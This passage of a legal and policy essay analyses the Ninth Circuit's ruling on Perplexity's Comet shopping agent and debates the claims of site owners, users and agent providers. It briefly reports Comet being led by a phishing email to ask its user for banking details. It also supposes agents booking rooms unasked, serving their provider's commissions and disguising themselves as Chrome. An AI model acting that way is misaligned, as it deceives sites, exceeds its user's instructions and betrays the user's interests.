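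Chesney called the question close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), although the comparison seemed to favor Amazon, which had also sent warnings and tried to block the agent. Her order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold while considering Perplexity's appeal.

### Why the appeals court reversed the order

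On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges overturned the injunction. They asked who had accessed Amazon's computers, which has to be settled before asking whether Amazon had authorised the access. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini set out the judges' reasoning.

1. To access a computer means to enter it, or to enter a particular part of it. The court took this definition from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search.
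2. Perplexity's servers don't enter Amazon's. Amazon sends the page to the customer's browser, and the Assistant passes screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity.
3. The Assistant can't "access" anything in the legal sense. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant is a tool.
4. The customer therefore accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. By themselves, receiving screenshots and sending instructions don't amount to access by Perplexity.
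5. Any remaining doubt should favour Perplexity. The same words define a crime, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. Amazon's reading might also have made criminals of customers who helped Perplexity to get in.

California's law defines access more broadly, but the court said it still depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win that claim either.

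The ruling depends less on the third step than it seems to, and more on the second, the route that the data takes. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court cited a definition of "whoever" that includes corporations and companies. Perplexity is a company, so it could break this law, and calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whether it is the customer's or Perplexity's. Stockopedia reports that at the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity the key so that Perplexity could go in.

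The court distinguished *Power Ventures* on the same ground. The judges in that case had focused on authorisation and largely assumed that the company had accessed Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Power Ventures' own systems also sent messages on Facebook without passing them through a user's computer. The court also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension had passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users. It accepted that the Assistant did more than that extension, so neither case was a close match.

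Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. To keep the injunction, Amazon needed to show it would probably suffer harm that money couldn't repair later. The judges found its complaint about a worse shopping experience too abstract, and thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. They also found only limited evidence of a security risk. If an agent skips a hotel's photographs or cancellation notice, the hotel will also struggle to show the kind of harm that justifies an urgent court order.

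### What the court left undecided

The ruling covers only "access" under the two hacking laws, on the facts of this case. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not rule out other claims against Perplexity. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

The judges also didn't need to decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had proved enough loss, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out. The appeal concerned an early order, so they were predicting which side would probably win on the evidence so far. A trial could produce different evidence, and other US appeals courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

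On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. It argued that the judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had failed to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). The earlier decision was probably *Power Ventures*. On 10 September, the court rejected the request and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

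Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Meta's Muse agent. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from the servers contradicts. If that statement was about which computers contact Amazon, the accusation could undermine the court's ruling, which relied on a finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon. The trial court would have to decide whether the accusation is true.

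### Would the ruling protect other agents?

Many agents work differently from Comet's Assistant. The table gives a rough judgement of how well the court's reasoning fits them.

| Type of agent | What contacts the site | Does the reasoning fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant, as the court understood it | The user's computer | Yes |
| A local agent that repeats an order the user set up | The user's computer | Probably |
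| A local agent that picks its own tasks | The user's computer | Doubtful |
| A remote agent carrying out a fresh request | The provider's computer | Doubtful |
| An agent that uses the provider's own account on the site | Depends on the design | Poorly |

The court asked whether Perplexity itself communicated with Amazon's servers. The provider of a remote agent, such as ChatGPT's cloud browser, would itself communicate with a site's servers. It could still argue that the user is the one accessing the site, using a computer borrowed from the provider.

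Older cases offer some support to both sides. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman contrasts two of them. *Cablevision* concerned a service that recorded television programmes on the company's equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, Ticketmaster won against a company that, as Goldman understands the facts, gave ticket brokers buying software and relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. *Cablevision* was a copyright case, and neither decision settles what the CFAA means for a remote agent.

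Even if the provider accesses the site, the hotel still has to show that it did so without authorisation. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying data from public pages wasn't unauthorised access, so a remote agent that reads the hotel's €158 public price probably wouldn't violate the CFAA. The case would look more like *Power Ventures* if the agent signed in to a member's account to get the €142 price after the hotel had told the provider to stay out.

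An agent that switches from a local to a remote browser, as Google's Gemini Spark can, would change category partway through a task. The guest's computer might contact the hotel at the start of the booking, and Google's servers might contact it at the end, although the guest gave only one instruction.

Agent providers therefore have a legal reason to keep the browser on the user's device. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. But in the Ninth Circuit, at least, site owners' hacking claims are weakest against local agents, which are also the hardest for them to recognise.

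The other doubtful case is an agent that acts without a fresh instruction. If a customer tells an agent to reorder detergent every month, the court's reasoning probably holds, because the customer has directed each purchase in advance. But an agent might also find a conference in the customer's calendar and sign in to a hotel account to book a room without being asked. The CFAA requires intentional access, and the customer didn't intend to access the hotel's site. If the agent is only a tool, either the provider accessed the site or nobody did so intentionally.

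The court left room for a different result if an agent had more autonomy or its developer had more control over it, but didn't say how much would be enough. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do for their users, with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

### Suing the customer

The court's footnote points site owners towards their terms of service. Amazon's customers have accounts and have agreed to its Conditions of Use, so Amazon can argue that a customer who sends an unauthorised agent breaks a contract. A hotel may have more trouble showing that a contract exists. US courts generally enforce online terms only if the visitor had reasonable notice of them and did something that showed agreement, so a link at the bottom of the page often isn't enough.

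An agent may click "I agree" to a site's terms on its user's behalf. Electronic transactions laws in most US states allow software to form a contract for a person, even if nobody reviews that step. The user could then be bound by a ban on agents that only the agent had seen, though a court might still ask whether the terms were fair or clearly displayed.

The harder problem is that the hotel would gain little by suing. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and a guest whose agent books a room for €142 and pays has caused the hotel very little loss. The hotel would do better to close the guest's account without a lawsuit, but that would turn away a paying guest.

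Goldman also worries that if sites can ban agents in their small print, people may have to check every site's terms before letting an agent open it. But he accepts that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that site owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors.

### Suing the agent provider

A contract claim against the provider would be more useful, since one judgment could affect all its users, but the owner first has to show that the provider agreed to the terms. Amazon's message to people using Muse refers to conditions "to which our customers have agreed", but a customer's agreement doesn't automatically bind Meta or Perplexity.

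Amazon would have had an easier case against Buy with Pro than against Comet, because Perplexity managed the Prime accounts itself. In 2024 Perplexity promised to keep its agents off Amazon's site until the two companies had agreed terms, and Amazon may also be able to rely on that promise. The strength of that argument would depend on exactly what the companies agreed, and most site owners have no such promise.

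LinkedIn lost to hiQ on the argument about public data under the CFAA, but later succeeded with a contract claim. The trial court found that hiQ's scraping and use of fake profiles broke LinkedIn's user agreement. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the case ended in December 2022 with a judgment, agreed by both companies, that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. A provider whose customers hold the accounts has a better defence, because *hiQ* concerned the company's own conduct under the agreement.

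The owner could instead argue that the provider knowingly led customers to break their contracts with the site, which US lawyers call tortious interference. Amazon's warnings would help prove that Perplexity knew about the terms. Amazon would still have to prove that Perplexity caused customers to break those terms and that this led to a loss. Perplexity could reply that the customers chose for themselves to use the Assistant.

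Trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property, would be hard to prove against an agent that makes a single booking. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent thousands of emails critical of Intel to its staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the messages had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. A hotel would need evidence of that kind of harm, such as agents loading so many pages that the site slowed down for other guests.

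Site owners might also try the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. This argument could be relevant to cases like Perplexity's update to evade Amazon's block. The law covers works such as photographs and written descriptions, but not bare facts such as the price of a room. A court would also have to decide whether a block on agents counts as a technical protection on copyrighted works.

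Trademark law mainly helps a site owner if a provider suggests a partnership that doesn't exist. An agent can normally use a hotel's name when it offers to book a room there. The hotel would have a stronger claim if the provider displayed the hotel's logo beside the words "official partner". Amazon's own agent was buying Sarah Burzio's stationery for customers without her consent. She might argue that shoppers thought she had joined the scheme, but she would need evidence of that confusion. Winning would force Amazon to change how it presented her products but might not stop it from buying them.

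A European hotel would face different rules. In a 2015 case between Ryanair and the price comparison site PR Aviation, the EU's Court of Justice held that a site owner can use a contract to restrict how others use a database, even if neither copyright nor the EU's database right protects it. That ruling helps a hotel with valid terms, but the hotel still has to show that either the agent provider or the guest agreed to them.

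### When the law lets the customer's service in

Some banking laws go further than the Ninth Circuit and require a business to admit a service that its customer has chosen. These laws apply to regulated services, not to every AI agent, but they are examples of how a legal right of access can work.

The clearest example is the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since 2018. A customer can let a licensed or registered company read payment account data or start payments from the account. The bank can't require a contract with that company first. It can refuse access for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised use, but it must report the refusal to its regulator.

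In return, the outside company has to identify itself to the bank and do only what the customer has requested. It can't use the data it collects for other purposes. Under a similar arrangement, Perplexity would have had to label the Assistant, as Amazon wanted, but Amazon couldn't have used the label simply to keep the Assistant out.

PSD2 doesn't give a general agent the right to operate a bank's website. A provider such as OpenAI would need the appropriate licence or have to work through a company that had one. The directive also covers only payment accounts. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2025 on rules to replace it. A separate proposal to extend data access to products such as savings, investments and insurance was still under negotiation at the end of that year. Both may have changed since then.

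In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for a person. "Agent" comes from older law about people and companies that represent others, so it doesn't automatically cover software. Banks and financial technology companies have argued over how far the definition extends to commercial data services.

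The Bureau issued its rule in October 2024. Banks would have had to share a customer's data free of charge with companies the customer had authorised, starting with the largest banks in April 2026. Those companies could have collected only what they reasonably needed for the service the customer had requested, and would have had to renew the customer's permission every year. The rule covered data but gave no one a right to move money or click through the bank's site.

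Banks challenged the rule in court, and in 2025 the Bureau decided to rewrite it. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule until the rewrite was finished. Meanwhile, JPMorgan Chase negotiated deals under which companies that collect data for financial apps pay for access. At the end of 2025, Americans nominally had a right to their bank data, but private contracts largely determined how outside services could use it. The Bureau's rewrite may since have changed that.

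The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including Amazon's shop, to give a service chosen by the user continuous, free access to the data that the user has provided or generated there. A shopping agent in Europe could use this right to get a customer's order history from Amazon, but not to place an order. The act doesn't cover a family-run hotel, which is far too small.

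## Whose wishes should prevail when user, site and agent provider disagree?

The law rarely decides what should happen when a hotel, its guest and an agent provider want different things. The hotel may want every guest to read its cancellation terms before booking. The guest may want to book without reading anything, and the provider may want one short approval screen that works the same way on every site. The hotel and the provider both say they are acting in the guest's interest, so agreeing that the user comes first does not fully resolve the disagreement.

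### The site owner's case

The site owner built the service, deals with the orders that go wrong and usually knows better than an outsider which steps are risky. Kaba (2025), Amazon's lawyer, makes this case to Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. He writes that Amazon has spent billions of dollars on a shop that helps customers find products through reviews, price, delivery speed, return rates and their own shopping history. An agent can miss much of this. Perplexity's Comet, for example, didn't offer customers the option to add a product to a delivery they already had coming, which can get it to them sooner.

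Kaba's other examples are more serious. When Perplexity placed orders through Amazon accounts it managed itself, customers risked trouble with returns. He also cites a report that Comet opened a malicious site from an obvious phishing email and prompted its user for banking details. He argues that a shop can't monitor agents or restrict the dangerous ones unless it can tell which visitors are agents.

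The News/Media Alliance argues in a brief supporting Amazon that users can't "pass along" their access to password-protected pages to a company that the site owner has told to stay out.

Amazon's best examples are returns and security. Its complaint about deliveries is weaker, because a customer may be happy to wait longer for a parcel to avoid having to shop. Amazon's own design doesn't always favour the customer. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed in support of Perplexity, cites a 2016 ProPublica investigation that found Amazon's algorithm hid the best deals from many customers.

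When the WebMCP team met the W3C TAG on 3 August, Google's Sarah Drasner worried that nobody was representing the people who make websites. She wanted them to have a voice "vs this just happening to them". Lola Odelola, who chaired the meeting, replied "User comes first", putting users ahead of site authors. Drasner didn't dispute that order. She later said that keeping users safe was her only interest, so her case for site owners rests on how their knowledge can help users. That supports the hotel explaining its cancellation terms, but not defending its ticked insurance box.

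### The user's case

Odelola was referring to the priority of constituencies. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026) puts the needs of users before those of page authors, and the needs of page authors before those of the companies that make browsers. The rule isn't absolute, partly because less content reaches users if pages become too hard to write.

The Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, has a similar principle. In *RFC 8890*, Nottingham sets out its view that standards should favour end users when their interests conflict with other parties'. His example is the browser, which stands between the site and the person and limits what the site's code can do on their computer. Without that limit, people would have to trust every website they visited with everything on their machine. A browser also lets people enlarge the text, translate a page or block an advertisement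 without asking the site's owner.

Perplexity claims the same freedom for people who use Comet. In its appeal, quoted in MediaPost's *Watchdogs To Court*, it argues that it no more accesses Amazon when a customer shops there with Comet than Apple does when a customer uses Safari. The Ninth Circuit largely agreed. According to PPC Land (2026), Perplexity also warned that Amazon's approach would let platforms use criminal law to block competing tools that their users had chosen to install.

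EFF gives examples of what users could lose. In 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of the Friendly Social Browser with legal action over a tool that changed the experience of visiting Facebook. Airlines have fought comparison sites for years. EFF cites an estimate that weaker fare comparison let airlines such as Southwest raise prices, sometimes by more than 20%, costing consumers $7.3 billion a year. Amazon's assistant Rufus covers only products sold on Amazon, so a customer limited to Rufus can't use it to compare prices elsewhere.

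These arguments have limits. EFF was objecting to the use of a hacking law, so someone could agree with its whole brief and still think a hotel may block agents by technical means. Nottingham and the W3C TAG are advising people who design standards, not businesses deciding whom to serve. Nottingham also counts people who sell and publish things online as end users, which includes the couple who run a family hotel. When end users' needs conflict, he recommends minimizing the harm to any of them.

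### The provider's case

Of the three, the agent provider has the weakest claim of its own. Browser makers come third in the W3C's order of priority, and AI agents, as Grigsby observes, aren't in it. The provider's best argument is that users are better off when an agent reads and uses every site in a consistent way.

An agent provider can show the total price, the deadline and any extras in the same place every time, and apply one rule about payments everywhere. Without this, someone comparing forty hotels would face forty layouts and sets of terms. An approval screen in the provider's own app is also harder to fake. The W3C's design principles warn that pages can imitate parts of the browser, as scammers did with JavaScript pop-ups, but a hotel's page can't normally draw inside ChatGPT's window.

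Site owners also have a poor record of serving visitors who use a site in an unusual way. *Concerns about coherent user-agent experience*, written by someone who works in web accessibility, points out that even owners who want to help disabled people tend to neglect them, because the work is complex. Owners may neglect their tools for agents in the same way.

A common interface could also help small businesses. Nabors expects it to make competition between shops more equal, since people who just want to buy something tend to choose the fastest way to get a good price. A hotel with fair terms but an ugly website might do better with agents than with people.

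But consistency also spreads mistakes. An agent that misreads "refundable" may repeat the error at every hotel it visits, whereas a guest would make one bad booking. The W3C's design principles also accept that browsers can't know exactly what a user expects from a particular site, and divide the responsibility for making things clear between browsers, sites and the people who design web features. Similarly, an agent provider can design a good approval screen but may not know that the hotel's front desk closes at ten.

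### Is an agent like a screen reader?

EFF warns that Amazon's position would let sites forbid screen readers and password managers. WebKit's comparison of agents with assistive technology goes further and implies that a site shouldn't treat an agent differently from its user. The W3C's design principles give a reason not to let sites detect assistive technology at all: detection reveals private information, and people who rely on the technology may feel unsafe visiting sites they don't know.

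That reason applies less strongly to agents. If every agent identified itself, the label would not reveal that a guest was blind, because other guests would be sending agents too. The blind guest would be harmed if the hotel used the label to turn all agents away. The comparison is therefore a better argument against blocking agents than against asking them to identify themselves.

The comparison between agents and screen readers also fails when the agent makes choices for the user. A screen reader can read out both prices, the cancellation deadline and the insurance box, and the guest decides what to do about them. An agent might mention only the room it picked. If a blind guest can't use the hotel's calendar and asks an agent to enter her dates, the agent is working as assistive technology. If it then decides that a room with a 48-hour limit is refundable enough, it is making a choice that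 a screen reader would have left to her.

### Ad blockers in the German courts

Ad blockers are a closer match, because they act against the site owner's wishes and cost the owner money. The German publisher Axel Springer has spent years in court against Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus.

Springer first relied on competition law. In April 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that offering an ad blocker isn't unfair competition, even if its maker lets advertisers pay to have certain ads shown (Morrison & Foerster, *German Federal Court*). A lower court had objected to those payments because it thought Adblock Plus had so many users that advertisers had to pay to avoid being blocked (The IPKat, *German FCJ declares AdBlock Plus legal*, 2018).

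Springer then argued under copyright law that the DOM tree expresses its own programming, so others can't alter it without permission. Two courts in Hamburg disagreed, and the higher one ruled in 2023 that changing how a page is displayed doesn't rework the code. But heise online's *Copyright* reports that on 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to that court because it hadn't looked closely enough at how a browser works. FSFE (2025) explains that copyright may protect the code a browser generates while it runs a page, in which case an ad blocker that alters this code could infringe copyright.

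In *German court decision*, eyeo replies that people who enlarge the text, block trackers or control what their children see would then depend on publishers' goodwill. The 2025 ruling didn't go that far, since it left the main question open.

Agents often read the same tree. The German judges drew on a European ruling that programs for cheating in computer games don't infringe copyright if they leave the game's code unchanged. By that test, an agent that reads the hotel's page and presses its buttons may be less likely to infringe than an ad blocker, because it changes less. But copyright also covers copying, so an agent that sends the whole tree to its provider's servers might raise a separate copyright question.

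The comparison with ad blockers fits reading better than buying. Someone who uses an ad blocker still sees the article and decides what to do next, and nobody has promised anything. An agent booking a hotel room can commit the guest to paying and the hotel to keeping the room free. If the agent misreads the terms, the guest may dispute the charge, and the hotel may already have turned somebody else away. People can rearrange a page on their own screen, but it doesn't follow that they can ignore the terms of a deal they make through it.

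### When the provider serves itself

Much of the provider's authority comes from the user, so it matters whether the agent works for the user. Adblock Plus is a mild example of an agent that may not fully do so. Its users want fewer ads, but advertisers can pay to get through if their ads meet Eyeo's standards, and more than 90% of users keep the default settings, which allow those ads. Many may be content with that. The German court decided that the arrangement was fair competition but did not decide whether it was best for users.

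Some browsers have worked against their users more openly. In *The Browser Is The User's Agent. But Who Is The User?*, someone who spent 15 years in the mobile phone industry recalls that the Windows Phone 7 browser refused to download music files without copy protection. It is hard to see how this helped users.

An agent that chooses and buys gives its provider more opportunities of this kind. Meta picks the retail partners for Muse, and companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in assistants. Personal data is another temptation. Kaba complains that Perplexity claims broad rights in its terms to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Perplexity says logins stay on the user's device. Both can be true, because a company can reserve rights that its software doesn't use, but the customer would then be relying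 on Perplexity not to start using them.

None of these examples shows an AI agent picking a worse product because its provider profited. If an agent did this, users and hotels would struggle to notice, because models' preferences already differ and can change with an update.

W3C's *User Agents* (2026) treats AI systems that use websites on people's behalf as user agents, like browsers, with duties of protection, honesty and loyalty. An honest agent shows its user which sources it relied on and what it did. A loyal agent puts the user's interests before everyone else's, including its maker's. By that standard, an agent can't hide a cheaper room to earn commission on a more expensive one.

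W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) relaxed its position on payment while writing *Web User Agents* (2026). The August draft allowed an agent to collect payment if it was fair and "agreed ahead of time". The October version drops both conditions. It accepts arrangements that the user agreed to only passively, such as a default that came with the device, but holds that the agent still owes its loyalty to the user, not to whoever pays. This lets a provider earn a commission that the user never actively agreed to, as long as the money doesn't affect what the agent does, which would be hard for the user to check. W3C and its members haven't endorsed the note, and it gives nobody the power to enforce it.

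Competition may be a better check. Nottingham argues that browser makers have a reason to look after users because people can switch browsers fairly easily. The October note also tells providers not to obstruct switching or lock in a user's history and passwords. Agents may still be harder to leave than browsers, especially if a rival would have to learn the user's preferences from scratch. Site owners can also make switching harder. If a shop admits only its partners' agents, its customers can't switch to another agent and keep shopping there.

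EFF supports technology companies when they stand up for their users and opposes them when they put their own interests first. The same test applies to the provider's claims against the hotel. An agent has its user's authority to ignore the breakfast offer when the user wants a cheap room. But if it ignores the whole hotel because the hotel pays no commission, it is serving its provider, which comes after the site owner in the W3C's order of priorities.

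### What the hotel should be able to insist on

The hotel has the strongest claim to insist on steps that determine what the guest will owe or that protect other people, and little claim to insist on those that mainly help it sell more. The table shows how this applies to the booking.

| Step | Should the hotel be able to insist? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the guest the total price and the cancellation deadline | Yes | They determine what the guest owes |
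| Checking that the guest qualifies for the €142 rate | Yes | Membership is a condition of the price |
| Limiting searches and unpaid bookings | Yes | Other guests need a working site and free rooms |
| Getting the guest's approval for this particular booking | Only if cancelling is no longer free | Otherwise the guest can undo a mistake |
| Showing photographs and the breakfast offer | No | The guest can decide what to look at |
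| Keeping the €12 insurance unless the guest objects | No | The guest never asked for it |
| Asking the reason for the trip | No | The hotel can provide the room without knowing |

The hotel can require that the guest learns about the 48-hour limit, but it should let her choose how. She need not read it on the hotel's page, since a screen reader, a translation or a line in a chat window would also do. The comparison with browsers is right in this respect, because browsers have always let people change how a page looks.

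Whether a user should have to approve a booking depends on timing. The W3C's design principles recommend asking people to confirm things only in exceptional cases, because people who are asked too often tire and start agreeing from habit. If an action is easy to undo, it's better to let people undo it than to ask them first. A guest who wants a room in three weeks could therefore tell her agent to book without asking and read the cancellation deadline in the confirmation. If she wants a room for tomorrow, the 48-hour cancellation limit has already passed, and she owes the full €142 as soon as the agent presses "Book". The hotel should then be able to insist that somebody asks her first.

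The guest might find that annoying and tell the agent to skip it. The October note gives the agent a reason to refuse. It allows an agent to help its user make a "credible commitment", a restriction that a site requires before it provides a service. In the note's example, browser makers agreed to make protected films hard to copy because they feared that studios would otherwise keep the films off the web. The TAG admits that many people think this was a mistake.

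For the hotel, the commitment could be that the agent won't complete a last-minute booking until the guest has seen the terms. The agent would still be loyal to the guest, because the restriction affects only this booking and she can go elsewhere. The hotel would have to trust the provider to show her the terms, since it can't see the provider's screen.

The late-cancellation charge fits the TAG's idea less well. A loyal commitment is supposed to leave users free to abandon the service "with no further consequences", but here cancelling late costs €142. An ordinary contract can justify the charge, but the hotel's case is much stronger if the guest knew about it when she booked.

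Other businesses could insist on more. A bank that may have to refund a stolen payment has good reason to require approval on a second device, even if the customer would rather skip it. But if a business requires eight or nine steps, the last few likely serve its own interests. Eric Goldman, in his comments on McCarthy's article, expects site operators to overclaim any power the law gives them.

The hotel can also reasonably ask agents to identify themselves, so it can trace a faulty one and contact its provider. It would have to offer them the same rooms and prices as other visitors. If it charged agents €158 for a room that members could book by hand for €142, a member's agent would have a good reason to pass itself off as Chrome.
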